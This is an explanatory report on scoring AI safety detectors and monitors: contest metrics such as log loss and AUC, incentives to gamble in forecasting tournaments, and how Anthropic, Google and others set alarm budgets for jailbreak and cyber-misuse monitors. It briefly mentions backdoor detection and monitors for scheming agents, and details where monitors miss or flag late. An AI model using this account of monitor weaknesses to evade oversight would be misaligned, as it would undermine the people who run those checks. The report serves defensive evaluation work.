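The Deepfake Detection Challenge, which ended in 2020, is an older example of a contest ranked by log loss. Facebook and its partners ran it to find detectors for videos with AI-generated or swapped faces. The winner had a log loss of 0.428 on the hidden videos, which is much better than predicting 50% for every video but would not have met TrojAI's target.

Some accounts of the contest call the winner's widely quoted 65.18% accuracy, and others call it average precision. It is probably the winner's log loss of 0.428 in another form, since the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the true labels is $e^{-0.428}=0.6518$. It doesn't mean that the winner misjudged 35% of the videos. A detector could classify far more than 65% of the videos correctly and still have a log loss of 0.428 if it was overconfident when wrong.

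Many teams' ranks changed greatly between the public leaderboard and the hidden videos. Log loss may have contributed, because a few confident errors can raise it substantially. Misjudging an extra 1% of videos with a confidence of 0.99 raises a detector's log loss by about 0.046. But the hidden videos also differed from the public ones, and teams could tune their detectors to the public leaderboard. Ranking the same entries by AUC on both sets would show how much of the reshuffling was due to log loss.

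Two later contests used AUC from the start, so they offer no comparison between metrics over time. The 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge set teams a task like TrojAI's. In the 2024 Inclusion contest on deepfakes, detectors with high AUCs were weak at low false-alarm rates, as Al Zami and colleagues also found with lies. The Inclusion result shows that a contest can reward detectors that would catch little under a strict limit on false alarms. It does not show that the teams would have built better detectors if the organisers had ranked them by detection rate.

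| Contest | Metric | What happened | Evidence that the metric was the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrojAI | Log loss | Teams calibrated and clipped their probabilities | Strong, since AUC rewards neither |
| TrojAI | Log loss | Detectors transferred poorly between rounds | Weak, since the models and backdoors changed |
| TrojAI | AUC | Four teams tied with perfect scores on 12 LLMs | Moderate; log loss could have separated them, but the test set was tiny |
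| Aletheia's Quest | Balanced accuracy, then AUC | A baseline nearly solved one validation set after the switch | Strong, since the detector's answers were the same |
| Aletheia's Quest | AUC | More teams and higher scores in the last week | Weak; the deadline and a new method explain much of it |
| Deepfake Detection Challenge | Log loss | Ranks changed between public and hidden videos | Weak, since the videos also changed |
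| Trojan Detection Challenge | AUC | No change of metric | None |
| Inclusion 2024 | AUC | High AUCs with weak detection at low false-alarm rates | Strong that AUC hid the weakness, weak that it caused it |

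## Prizes for rank and honest probabilities: evidence from forecasting tournaments

Most contests, including those for detectors, award prizes to the top-ranked teams. Under a proper scoring rule, honest probabilities still give a team the best expected score, but other probabilities can give it a better chance of a top place. The best evidence on how entrants respond comes from forecasting tournaments, where people or programs state probabilities for future events.

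### Why a prize for first place rewards exaggeration

*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) describes two forecasters competing over a single event, which one believes is 80% likely and the other 90%. If both report honestly, the 80% forecaster wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks is 20% likely. If she reports 95% instead, she wins whenever it does happen. By her own estimate, this quadruples her chance of winning to 80%, while her expected Brier score worsens only from 0.16 to 0.1825.

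She needs to know roughly what her rival will say, but the incentive extends beyond this example. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, modelled forecasters who care about both their own score and beating someone else. They found that these forecasters should typically exaggerate towards 0 or 1. Well-calibrated forecasters then look overconfident, as does anyone who takes their reported probabilities at face value. A reader who knows how much they exaggerate can correct for it.

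Witkowski and colleagues also prove that no contest with a deterministic rule for picking the winner can make honesty strictly better than every alternative. With $m$ yes-or-no events, there are $2^m$ possible combinations of results. Once the rivals' forecasts are fixed, each forecast a contestant could submit wins under some of these combinations and loses under the rest. There are infinitely many possible forecasts but only finitely many ways to divide the combinations into wins and losses, so some different forecasts must win in exactly the same circumstances. A forecaster who believes one of them has the same chance of winning after reporting another.

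This result shows only that honesty can't always be the single best choice. It doesn't show that forecasters gain by being dishonest, or how much dishonesty distorts the forecasts.

### What the winners did

Kaggle, a company that hosts data-science contests, runs one each March on the US college basketball tournament. Entrants give a probability for every possible pairing of teams, and in 2017 Kaggle used log loss to score the predictions for games that were played. Andrew Landgraf, a statistician, won that year, beating more than 440 competitors according to Battelle's *The Statistician Way to Win Your College Hoops Bracket*.

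Landgraf described his method in an interview excerpted in *wisdom of week 20* (2017). He built one model to predict the games and another, trained on entries from 2015, to predict what his rivals would submit. He then simulated the tournament and the leaderboard 10,000 times and looked for the pair of entries that most often put him in the top five. He estimated that his honest probabilities would have given him a 15% chance of a top-five place, and that the optimised pair gave him a 25% chance.

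Some of that gain may have come from having two entries instead of one, and both figures come from his own simulation. The simulation was reasonably realistic. It predicted the fifth-place score well in both 2016 and 2017, although it underestimated how many entrants would do well in 2017.

Other entrants used a simpler trick. StatsbyLopez's *On log-loss and scoring the NCAA tournament* describes submitting the same forecasts twice and changing only the final. One entry gave teams from the left side of the draw a 100% chance of winning it, and the other did the same for teams from the right. In simulations of the 2014 tournament, this roughly doubled the chance of winning the contest. One of the entries was sure to be right about the final. If that game is a coin flip, being right lowers the entry's log loss on it by 0.69 compared with a forecast of 50%, or by 0.011 when averaged over 63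 games, which is a useful lead in a close contest. Arfa (2015) reported in a talk that the winner's log loss in 2015 was 0.439 and the median team's was 0.489, and that most of the top teams and most of the bottom teams had gambled on a few games.

With so few games, luck matters a great deal even without gambling. Pleuss and Turner report in *Model Deep Dive* that their model came 2nd of 707 in 2021 and 430th of 930 a year later, after only minor changes. They also say that Kaggle replaced log loss with the Brier score in 2023. Under the Brier score, calling a coin-flip final correctly improves a score by 0.004 instead of 0.011, but the incentive to gamble remains, and a wrong call carries a much smaller penalty.

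A gamble can also cover many questions at once. Astral Codex Ten's *Who Predicted 2022?* reports on a contest in which 508 people gave probabilities for 71 questions, scored by log loss. The winner, Ryan Kupyn, thought other entrants were underrating the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine, and that an invasion would also affect inflation and asset prices. He therefore gave higher probabilities on all of these questions than he would have given for each one alone. He expected to do much worse than average if there was no invasion, but he considered last place no worse than second. The entrant who came eighth also admitted deliberate overconfidence, because the organisers had promised glory to the winner.

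These accounts show that skilled entrants gamble and that some win, but not how often gambling works, because nobody interviews the people who gambled and lost. In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen (2021) tried to measure the advantage of gambling by simulation. In a tournament with five questions about quantities and 30 rivals, a forecaster who knew the true distributions reached the top three 13.5% of the time by reporting them honestly. Distorting one answer raised this to 16.2%, and distorting two to 17.3%.

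They found that the gain from distorting a single answer mostly disappeared after about ten questions. But in a larger simulated tournament, with 30 questions and 100 entrants, the forecaster who knew the true distribution reached the top five about 10% of the time, compared with about 15% for some less accurate entrants, whose scores varied more.

### Scores that reward dishonesty without a prize

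Sempere and Lawsen also found a fault unrelated to rank. The forecasting platforms Good Judgment Open and CSET-Foretell let people update their forecasts while a question was open and averaged the Brier score over that time. If the event happened early, they averaged only over the days up to then, so early forecasts counted for more if the event happened than if it didn't.

Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening after two weeks, and otherwise the question closes after a year with the answer "no". A forecaster who states $q$ for the first two weeks and 0 afterwards has an expected penalty of

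$$0.1\,(1-q)^2+0.9\times\tfrac{2}{52}\,q^2.$$

This is smallest at $q=0.74$, although the forecaster believes the probability is 10%. The platforms could have fixed the problem by dividing by the planned length of the question in both cases, which moves the minimum back to 10%. Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it already knew about the problem. It had raised it during an earlier US intelligence forecasting programme, but the other participants voted against changing the rule.

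An organiser could easily make the same mistake with a monitor that scores every step of an agent's run. Suppose 10% of runs are bad, and bad runs last 10 steps while harmless ones last 100. If the organiser averages the Brier penalty within each run and then across runs, a step in a bad run counts ten times as much as a step in a harmless one. At the first step, with no evidence yet, the monitor minimises its expected penalty by outputting a 53% probability that the run is bad, instead of the true 10%. Giving every step the same weight removes this incentive.

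Averaging scores only over the questions a forecaster chooses to answer also rewards skipping uncertain questions. Sempere and Lawsen show that someone with an average Brier score of 0.09 should skip every question with a probability between 10% and 90%, even if they know the probability exactly. In the 2022 contest, an entrant who tied for third place said he had skipped many questions on which he expected to be average or worse. A detector contest that leaves abstentions out of the average gives developers the same incentive to have their detectors abstain on uncertain cases.

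Metaculus, another forecasting platform, had the opposite problem. It awarded points that accumulated across questions, and Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes a 2021 dispute about them. Everyone agreed the rule was proper, but the bloggers Zvi Mowshowitz and Ross Rheingans-Yoo objected that on many questions forecasters gained points even if they were as wrong as possible. Someone who spent a second on each of a thousand questions could outscore someone who spent an hour on one.

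Anthony Aguirre, a founder of Metaculus, replied that the site becomes more useful as people make more predictions, and that careful forecasts still earned more points per question. A lazy forecaster did best by copying the crowd's current probability, which would not make the crowd's forecast less accurate. Sempere and Lawsen add that such copies make the crowd's forecast slower to respond to news, because lazy forecasters seldom update. They also found that at least one of the top ten forecasters had done worse per question than the crowd.

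Both sides have a point, since they wanted the score for different purposes. Points that reward activity can help a platform collect forecasts but are a poor way to find the best forecaster. A leaderboard that added up detectors' points from optional test sets would likewise be a poor way to find the best detector.

Cash prizes on Metaculus also discouraged people from sharing what they knew. One top-ten forecaster told Sempere and Lawsen that he had begun commenting less, especially in tournaments with prizes, because comments helped his rivals. That is a serious drawback for a safety contest, where the methods may be more valuable than the ranking. All three platforms may have changed their rules since 2021, so an organiser copying one would need to check the current version.

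### When to extremize and when to hedge

A team gambling for first place usually pushes its probabilities toward 0 or 1, but a team that is far ahead has a reason to hedge. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2025) proves this for contests scored by the Brier score. In the paper's example, one forecaster knows the true probability of each event, while the rivals know nothing and state 50%.

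Suppose the true probabilities are all 90% or 10%. An informed forecaster who states them honestly loses to the rivals if more than 30% of the events have the less likely outcome. Stating 70% and 30% instead raises that limit to 40%, which makes losing less likely but worsens the expected score. Monroe and colleagues show that this incentive to misreport persists for any number of events, contrary to a common belief that honesty is best in a long contest.

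The gain from hedging is tiny, though. With 32 events, the honest forecaster loses about once in 1,200 contests, and the hedger less than once in 100,000. A team that cared at all about its probabilities would have little reason to hedge. This kind of hedging also leaves the order of the scores unchanged, so an operator could undo it by recalibrating the detector.

Monroe and colleagues find, however, that two forecasters should both state nearly honest probabilities when each has a real chance of winning and is unsure what the other will state. They expect extremizing when there are many good forecasters, since each has to beat the best of the others.

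Hedging also makes sense when there is a pass mark, as in TrojAI, because one very confident error can push a team's log loss above the limit.

| Prize and scoring rule | Team's position | Best departure from honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Money in proportion to any proper score | Any | None, unless the team dislikes risk |
| First place, by Brier score or log loss | Level with rivals or behind | Moving away from rivals' probabilities, usually by extremizing |
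| First place, by Brier score | Far ahead | Hedging towards rivals' probabilities |
| Pass mark, by log loss | Likely to pass | Hedging against one very large penalty |
| Pass mark, by log loss | Likely to fail | Extremizing, since only a lucky result will pass |

### A new attack family as a single event

Detector contests usually have far more items than a forecasting tournament has questions. If the items are independent, a team is unlikely to win by gambling on probabilities far from its honest ones. Suppose a test set has 5,000 independent items, each with a 20% chance of being bad, and every rival states 0.20. A team that states 0.15 throughout beats them only if fewer than 17.4% of the items are bad, and the chance of that is less than one in 100,000. The team could still break the tie by stating 0.199, which would win about 46% of the time, but so small a distortion would do no harm.

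The danger comes from groups of items that will all get the same label. Suppose the test set includes a block of prompts unlike any in the training data, such as requests for a new kind of security script. The teams don't know whether the organisers will label the whole block as attacks or as harmless. Ten teams report a probability of 0.20 that the block will be labelled as attacks. An eleventh team also believes the probability is 0.20, and all eleven are tied on the rest of the test set.

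If the eleventh team also states 0.20, it has a one-in-eleven chance of winning the tie, or 9%. If it states 0.15, it wins whenever the block is harmless, which it believes is 80% likely. The expected cost in log loss on the block is

$$0.2\ln\frac{0.20}{0.15}+0.8\ln\frac{0.80}{0.85}=0.009.$$

If the block makes up 5% of the test set, the expected cost to the overall log loss is less than 0.0005.

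A team that is slightly behind can use the same block to catch up. By stating a probability close to 0, it can gain up to 0.011 on the overall score if the block is harmless. A team that is 0.05 behind has to bet that the block is bad instead. Stating 0.55 puts it ahead if the block is bad, which raises its chance of winning from zero to 20%. Under AUC, a team could gamble similarly by moving the whole block to the top or bottom of its ranking.

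The rivals can also gamble. If only first place matters, one stable outcome is for nine teams to state 0 and two to state 1. Each of the nine then has an 8.9% chance of winning, each of the two has a 10% chance, and no team can improve its chances by switching. The average entry is 18%, close to the 20% that all the teams believe, although no team states 20%.

This is an extreme example of a more general finding that competition can improve the average forecast. Lichtendahl and colleagues (2013), in *The Wisdom of Competitive Crowds*, studied contests in which the forecast closest to an unknown quantity wins. Each forecaster has both shared and private information. Honest forecasts all rely on the shared information, so any error in it remains in their average. Competitors who want to stand out rely more on their private information, and the errors in that information tend to cancel out.

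For example, suppose ten forecasters each average a shared public estimate with their own private one, and all eleven estimates have independent errors with a variance of 1. The average of these honest forecasts has a mean squared error of 0.275. If competition leads the forecasters to put 70% of the weight on their private estimates, the mean squared error of the average falls to 0.139, even though each forecaster's own rises from 0.50 to 0.58.

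That doesn't make gaming a good way to build a combined detector. The result is about simple averages of estimates of a quantity. Witkowski and colleagues note that better ways of combining forecasts consistently beat simple averaging and can use honest reports. An operator who deploys only the winning detector also gets that detector's gamed probabilities, not the average.

The evidence of deliberate gambling comes from contests with dozens of questions, so we can't infer from it how often detector teams gamble. But a ranking can depend on a block of unfamiliar items even if nobody gambles on purpose. If teams' detectors happen to treat a new kind of item differently, the winner may be the team whose detector gets those items right by default. This may partly explain the rank changes in the Deepfake Detection Challenge.

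### Language models that bet on one outcome

Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn about this problem in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, which covers tests of LLMs that predict future events. For instance, many questions about US politics in 2025 depended on who won the 2024 presidential election. A model forecasting before the election could do very well by assuming one candidate would win and answering every question accordingly.

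Suppose one election settles every question in a benchmark, and its two candidates are equally likely to win. An honest model assigns 50% to each answer and has a log loss of 0.693. A model that assigns 90% to the answers that would follow from one candidate's victory has a log loss of 0.105 if that candidate wins and 2.303 if the other does. Its expected loss is 1.204, much worse than the honest model's. But if the benchmark includes models that favor each candidate in this way, one of them will always rank first.

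The gamble need not be intentional. Models may have different biases, and an organiser who picks the best score will tend to pick a model whose bias happened to match the outcomes. Paleka and colleagues say it is unclear whether current models bet consistently in this way, since their answers to related questions are often incompatible.

They recommend testing models over several separate periods so that no single election affects every period. Adding more questions from the same period helps much less. A detector contest can apply the same idea by counting attack families or data sources instead of prompts.

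### Remedies and their costs

Using more independent blocks makes gambling less likely to win. Suppose ten blocks each depend on a separate coin flip. A model that assigns 90% to one side of each must be right on at least eight to beat an honest model that assigns 50%, and the chance of that is about 5%. But if 20 models gamble independently, the chance that at least one of them beats the honest model is 67%. With 30 blocks, that chance falls to 15%. However, each block needs a new attack family or source of data, and some uncertainties, such as how strictly the organisers will apply a definition, may affect every block.

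Private test sets make it harder for teams to see where a gamble would help. Monroe and colleagues also suggest showing less on the leaderboard, because teams distort their forecasts most when they know they are far ahead or far behind. Secrecy can't prevent gambling altogether. In the example with ten rivals, nobody had seen the labels, and a team can program its detector to give a chosen score to anything unfamiliar. Landgraf could predict his rivals' entries from those of an earlier year. Hiding the leaderboard also removes feedback that honest teams could use to improve.

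Awarding prizes for several places weakens the incentive to misreport, but removing it takes many prizes. With five prizes and all eleven tied teams honest, each has a 45% chance of winning one, but a team that instead states 0.15 has an 80% chance. Honesty becomes the better choice only if at least nine of the eleven win a prize, and teams then have little reason to build a better detector. Landgraf was aiming for the top five, not just first place.

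Paying every team in proportion to a proper score restores the incentive to be honest. Kilgour and Gerchak (2004), in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, designed payments based on the difference between a forecaster's score and the average of the others' scores, so the total can stay within a fixed budget. But many small payments cost more to administer than one large prize and attract less attention. Forecasters with poor scores may also have to pay, unless the organiser subsidises them. And since the payment is relative, a team could benefit from entering bad forecasts under other names. Sempere and Lawsen describe the same trick on forecasting platforms.

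Witkowski and colleagues keep the single prize but award it by lottery. Their mechanism, called ELF (Event Lotteries Forecasting), gives each of $n$ forecasters a chance of winning equal to

$$\frac1n+\frac1n\left(R_i-\overline{R}_{-i}\right),$$

where $R_i$ is the forecaster's score on a scale from 0 to 1, with higher being better, and $\overline{R}_{-i}$ is the average score of the others. One minus the Brier penalty is a suitable score. When there are several events, each forecaster's chance is the average of these figures. The chances always add up to 1, and a forecaster gets the best chance by being honest, whatever the others do and even if the events are related.

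For the eleventh team in the earlier example, stating 0.15 would now lower its chance of winning slightly, from 9.09% to 9.07%. The small size of this drop also shows ELF's main weakness, that accuracy hardly affects who wins. In a contest with $n$ teams, no team's chance of winning can exceed $2/n$, so even a perfect detector would lose a 30-team contest at least 93% of the time. A team could also improve its chances by entering many times. ELF needs a bounded score, so it can't use ordinary log loss. Witkowski and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, no honest contest can always give the better chance of winning to the forecaster with the better expected log score.

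A second version, I-ELF, holds a separate lottery for each event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. If the events are independent, the best forecaster's chance of winning the prize approaches 100% as the number of events grows. I-ELF guarantees honesty only if forecasters believe the events are independent, so the guarantee wouldn't hold for a block of similar attacks unless the organiser treated the block as one event.

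I-ELF can also need a very large test set. Suppose ten teams have similar scores, and the best team's Brier score is 0.02 better than the runner-up's. Its chance of winning each lottery is only about 0.2 percentage points higher, so it needs about 110,000 independent items to have a 95% chance of finishing ahead of the runner-up. Ranking the two by average Brier score would take about 270 items to give the same chance, if the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 0.2 per item. The organiser could reduce the noise by drawing each lottery many times, but this would bring the result closer to an ordinary ranking by Brier score and restore the incentive to gamble.

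Lotteries don't help much if teams mainly want to be known for having the best score. Sempere and Lawsen suggest keeping the winners anonymous, but then the organiser may have to offer more money to attract the same teams.

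## Setting metrics for a detector built and tested in-house

An internal evaluation has no prize, so developers have little reason to gamble on extreme probabilities. But the same team often trains a detector, picks the best version and approves it for use, and may be tempted to use one metric for all three steps. A loss that suits training is too loosely related to the operator's decision to justify approval. And once a team has used a test set to pick the best version, that version's score on the set is probably too high.

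### A metric for each stage

| Stage | Metric | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Log loss or another smooth proper loss | Training data |
| Selection | A score limited to the operator's range of costs or false-alarm rates | Validation data, which the team can reuse |
| Approval | Detection and false-alarm rates at a frozen threshold | Fresh data that resembles real traffic, used once |

Developers can make the training loss better reflect the final decision while keeping it smooth. Some monitors score a conversation after every token (a word or part of one) and raise an alarm if any single score is high, but the labels usually cover the whole conversation. Cunningham and colleagues point out that when two conversations share a harmless opening and only one later turns harmful, ordinary log loss pushes the score for the opening towards 50%. Their version gives most of the weight to the tokens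 with the highest scores, so a low score on the opening adds almost nothing to the loss, while a confident false alarm adds a lot. Scores trained this way may need recalibrating before anyone reads them as probabilities.

A bounded Brier score works well for selection if the team can state a range of cost ratios. Partial AUC works well if the team can state only a range of false-alarm rates. *Training deliberative monitors for black box scheming*, a project that trains LLMs to recognise scheming agents, uses partial AUC as its main metric because deployment and human auditing require few false alarms.

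If a team selects on the approval metric itself, the hard limit makes scores jump. Kramár and colleagues sometimes measured their Gemini probes with cut-offs on the false-alarm rate, and found the jumps in the results too confusing. Selecting on the approval data would also use up the only data that can give a fair estimate of the selected detector's performance.

For approval, the team should write down the pass mark first and collect enough harmless traffic that a good detector is likely to pass. Suppose the alarm budget is 0.1%, and the team wants 95% confidence that the true false-alarm rate is lower. With 2,995 harmless conversations, a detector can pass only if it flags none of them, so a detector with a true rate of 0.05% would pass only 22% of the time. With 20,000 conversations, a detector can pass with up to 12 false alarms. The same detector would then pass 79% of the time, while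 one with a true rate of exactly 0.1% would pass 4% of the time.

Real traffic rarely has labels, but a team can run the detector on it without acting on the flags, which developers call a shadow deployment. Cunningham and colleagues measured their 0.05% flag rate this way over a month. Such checks can continue after approval. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists audits of current internal traffic alongside tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks.

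If a team revises a failed detector and retests it on the same data, that data has become selection data. It helps if someone outside the team holds the approval set and reports only whether the detector passed.

### What developers publish about their own detectors

Anthropic and Google weighed errors differently. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's first system, which had one classifier for prompts and one for replies. A prototype built to stop as many attacks as possible refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai. For the improved version, Anthropic tried many pairs of thresholds and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false alarms. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) uses the same rule, where the limit represents the number of false alarms reviewers can handle. Kramár and colleagues at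 Google minimised a weighted sum of error rates, with no fixed limit on false alarms.

In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) report on a probe built at the AI company Reflection AI. They also used a limit, but counted whole transcripts of AI agents at work.

| Developer | Selection | Alarm budget | Measured false alarms or refusals | Cost |
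|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Most jailbreaks caught within the budget | On WildChat, 0.5 points of extra false alarms for long conversations and 5% for single prompts; 5 extra points on OR-Bench | 0.38 points of extra refusals on 5,000 Claude.ai conversations | 23.7% more computing than Claude alone |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Fewest successful attacks within the budget | 0.1% of WildChat | 0.05% of a month's production traffic | 3.5% of the previous generation's cost |
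| Google DeepMind, 2026 | Lowest weighted error | None | 0.7% of short and 1.2% of long harmless coding prompts | Over 10,000 times cheaper than an LLM classifier |
| Reflection AI, 2026 | Highest detection rate at 5% false alarms | 1% or 5% of harmless validation transcripts | 0.98% or 5.4% of harmless test transcripts | 0.6% less output, with one extra GPU |

These systems shouldn't be ranked by their false-alarm rates, because the rates count different things on different traffic. The compute figures also have different baselines. The 3.5% is a share of the compute used by Anthropic's earlier safeguards, not of the compute used to run Claude. Much of the saving came from probes. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) had found that a linear probe could match a separate classifier 2% of the size of the guarded model,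 with almost no extra compute. *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring close to Anthropic's 2025 figure.

Anthropic's results also show that a refusal budget set on public data only loosely predicts refusals in production. Cunningham and colleagues set two of their earlier systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, but in production one refused 0.073% of traffic and the other 0.038%. The 2025 increase of 0.38 points is imprecise because it amounts to only 19 of 5,000 conversations, so the true increase could have been anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.6 points.

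The evidence on detection is even weaker. Cunningham and colleagues measured robustness by how often hired testers found a serious weakness. The testers found one in 198,000 attempts on the final system and 13 in 695,000 on the previous one. At the previous system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 weaknesses on average, but there would still be about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The final system is probably more robust, but this count alone isn't enough to establish that.

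The ranking of classifiers by weighted error can depend heavily on the weights. Gemini 2.5 Flash, an LLM prompted for a verdict, ranked first when Kramár and colleagues gave missed attacks a weight of 5, but eighth when they used a weight of 1. The probes could move to stricter thresholds under the new weights, but Flash gives only a yes or no, so it has no threshold to adjust. A simple attention probe rose from ninth to third, even though it missed 92% of attacks placed in very long prompts. An approval test should therefore set a minimum detection rate for each important type of attack as well as a limit on the overall error.

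### The cyber-misuse study in detail

Alfano and colleagues built their probe, ICP, to detect when somebody uses an AI agent for a cyberattack. An LLM judge divided each transcript into passages, each covering one request, action or explanation, and labelled them harmful or harmless. ICP scores every token, and a transcript is flagged if any passage crosses the threshold. They compared ICP with other probes and with three LLM classifiers that gave each passage a whole-number score from 0 to 100.

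They set every monitor's thresholds on the same 3,846 harmless validation transcripts, to flag at most 1% of them in a strict setting and 5% in a looser one. Then they froze the thresholds. ICP flagged 0.98% of the harmless test transcripts in the strict setting and 5.4% in the looser one, so the budgets seemed to hold almost exactly. The results by data source are much less even. (The numbers of harmless transcripts from the synthetic and vendor sources follow from the published totals and percentages.)

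| Source | Harmless transcripts | Flagged, 1% setting | Flagged, 5% setting | Harmful transcripts caught, 1% setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic attacks and tasks | 1,413 | 0.21% | 2.5% | 92.1% |
| Deployment data | 1,818 | 1.32% | 6.9% | 72.7% |
| Gray Swan (vendor) | 57 | 1.75% | 19.3% | 77.0% |
| Handshake (vendor) | 166 | 3.61% | 9.6% | 93.2% |
| SWE-chat (separate coding sessions) | 3,217 | 0.09% | 0.56% | none in set |

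Synthetic transcripts made up two-fifths of the harmless test set and lowered the average. On deployment data, the 5% setting exceeded its budget by about three standard errors, which is unlikely to be due to chance, though the small overshoot at the 1% setting could be due to chance. The 19.3% for Gray Swan is very uncertain because it comes from only 11 flagged transcripts.

On ordinary coding sessions, the looser threshold flagged barely a tenth of what its budget allowed. An operator with only that kind of traffic could lower the threshold and catch more attacks, while one whose traffic resembled the deployment data would have to raise it. Neither operator can use a pooled test set to choose a threshold unless the set's mix of sources matches their traffic.

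ICP's lead over Kimi K3, one of the LLM classifiers, depends on whether results are counted by passage or by transcript. At the 5% setting, ICP caught 93.1% of harmful passages and Kimi K3 caught 72.7%. But the 5% refers to transcripts, and by passage ICP wrongly flagged 10.8% and Kimi K3 7.2%. By transcript, their detection rates were almost level, at 94.1% and 92.6%. At the 1% setting, ICP still had a clear lead by transcript, catching 80.2% compared with Kimi K3's 64.9%.

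Passages are the right unit for scoring if an alarm leads to a single reply being corrected, and transcripts are if it ends the session. The choice of unit also matters for training. Alfano and colleagues found that training the same probe design with one label per transcript, instead of one per passage, raised its partial AUC for transcripts from 0.947 to 0.958 but lowered it for passages containing users' requests from 0.900 to 0.641. A team comparing the two probes only on transcript scores would have chosen the one that could hardly locate the harm.

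A monitor can correctly flag a harmful transcript but do so too late. Of the 2,660 harmful transcripts that ICP flagged at the 5% setting, it flagged 795 only after the first harmful passage. If the monitor is supposed to block harm, the approval test should report these late flags separately.

Tied scores gave ICP a slight advantage in the comparison. A 1% false-alarm limit on 3,846 transcripts allows 38 false alarms. ICP used all 38, but Kimi K3 used only 23 because of ties between its whole-number scores. Comparing both monitors at 23 false alarms would remove this advantage.

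Ties don't explain ICP's lead here, because Kimi K3 raised more false alarms than ICP on the test transcripts (1.22% against 0.98%) and still caught fewer harmful ones. Ties may explain part of the poor result for another LLM classifier, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which caught 40.1% of harmful transcripts but wrongly flagged only 0.46% of harmless ones.

A second test used single requests instead of long transcripts. ICP had the highest AUC, 0.962, but all three LLM classifiers had a higher partial AUC for false-alarm rates up to 10%. With thresholds frozen at the setting for a 1% false-alarm rate, ICP caught 67.6% of harmful requests and wrongly flagged 15 of the 750 harmless ones, while GLM-5.3 Flash caught 62.2% and wrongly flagged two. A reader who saw only the detection rates "at 1%" would pick ICP, but many operators would prefer GLM-5.3 Flash because it raised fewer false alarms.

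The same LLM judge labelled the training and test data, so a probe can score well by copying the judge's mistakes. Some of ICP's apparent false alarms may also be correct. It flagged 21% of passages labelled harmless in harmful transcripts, compared with 0.8% of passages in entirely harmless transcripts. When Alfano and colleagues read flagged passages from the harmful transcripts, many appeared to contain harmful content that the judge had missed.

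The 0.6% loss of output needs the same care because it assumes a fifth GPU for the probe, in addition to the four that run the agent's model. Output per GPU falls by about 20%. If the probe shares one of the four, output falls by 4.8% with 64 users, and the median wait for the first token rises from 288 to 385 milliseconds.

### Why the winner's score is too high

Suppose a team tests twenty versions of a detector on 200 attacks, and every version would catch exactly 70% of attacks in the long run. Each measured detection rate has a standard error of

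$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7\times0.3}{200}}=0.032,$$

or 3.2 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the highest of twenty measurements is on average 1.87 standard errors above the truth. The winner will therefore seem to catch about 76% of attacks, but on fresh attacks it will catch 70%, like all the others.

| Versions tested | Winner's average measured detection rate | True rate |
|---|---|---|
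| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 72% | 70% |
| 5 | 74% | 70% |
| 20 | 76% | 70% |
| 100 | 78% | 70% |
| 2,500 | 81% | 70% |

This can easily lift a detector's score above a pass mark. If approval requires a measured rate of at least 75%, any one version has about a 7% chance of passing by luck, while the best-scoring of the twenty has about a 76% chance.

The inflation is smaller when all versions face the same attacks, because the versions tend to miss the same ones. If their measurement errors have a correlation of 0.75, the inflation halves to about 3 points. Selection is still worth doing when some versions really are better. If the true rates vary as much as the measurement errors, the version with the highest measured rate out of twenty will score about 79% but really catch about 74%, so the team gains four points by selecting it when the measurement would lead them to expect nine.

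For one design of the Gemini probes, the version that Kramár and colleagues chose on validation data had a test error of 0.045, while the version that happened to do best on the test data, out of 100, had an error of 0.022. Reporting the lower number would have halved the apparent error. For another design, the version that did best on validation data did slightly worse on test data than a typical version, so selecting on validation data didn't help.

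Automated search makes this worse because it tries many candidates. AlphaEvolve, the Google system that wrote new probe designs, tested about 2,500 of them. Kramár and colleagues think that much of the early progress came from lucky training runs, and the gains were smaller on test data than on validation data. They reduced the noise by training each design several times before scoring it, and recommend tracking metrics that the search isn't optimising.

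Reusing a test set matters more when the team has made more choices with it. Cunningham and colleagues combined pairs of classifiers using weights picked on the test set, which favours the combinations over single classifiers. The effect was probably small for their best pair, since they had only one weight to choose and equal weights did almost as well. Alfano and colleagues searched 648 configurations, but they used validation data, so the search didn't inflate their test results.

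The most reliable remedy is to test the winner once on fresh data and report only that result. Several other steps make the selection itself more trustworthy:

- Record how many versions the team tried, including those it abandoned, so that a reader can estimate the inflation.
- Use more test items. Four times as many halve the standard error, and with it the inflation.
- Score all versions on the same items and look at the differences between them, which are usually less noisy than the scores.
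- Resample the data and repeat the whole selection, to see how often the same version wins.

Kramár and colleagues did something similar to the last of these by resampling their training runs. Their chosen design beat simple linear probes every time, but it beat AlphaEvolve's design only 51% of the time and a close variant of itself 48% of the time. When designs are that close, the team may as well take the cheapest or simplest one.

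### Diagnosing a metric from its symptoms

| Symptom | Likely fault in the metric | Check that confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| High AUC but few detections | AUC gives most of its weight to false-alarm rates above the budget | Recompute the area within the budget. If it is also high, the threshold is probably too strict, so compare the measured false-alarm rate with the budget |
| Good detection but too many alarms | The team set the threshold on unrepresentative traffic, or counted steps when reviewers read whole runs | Apply the frozen threshold to recent harmless traffic and count alarms by source and by run |
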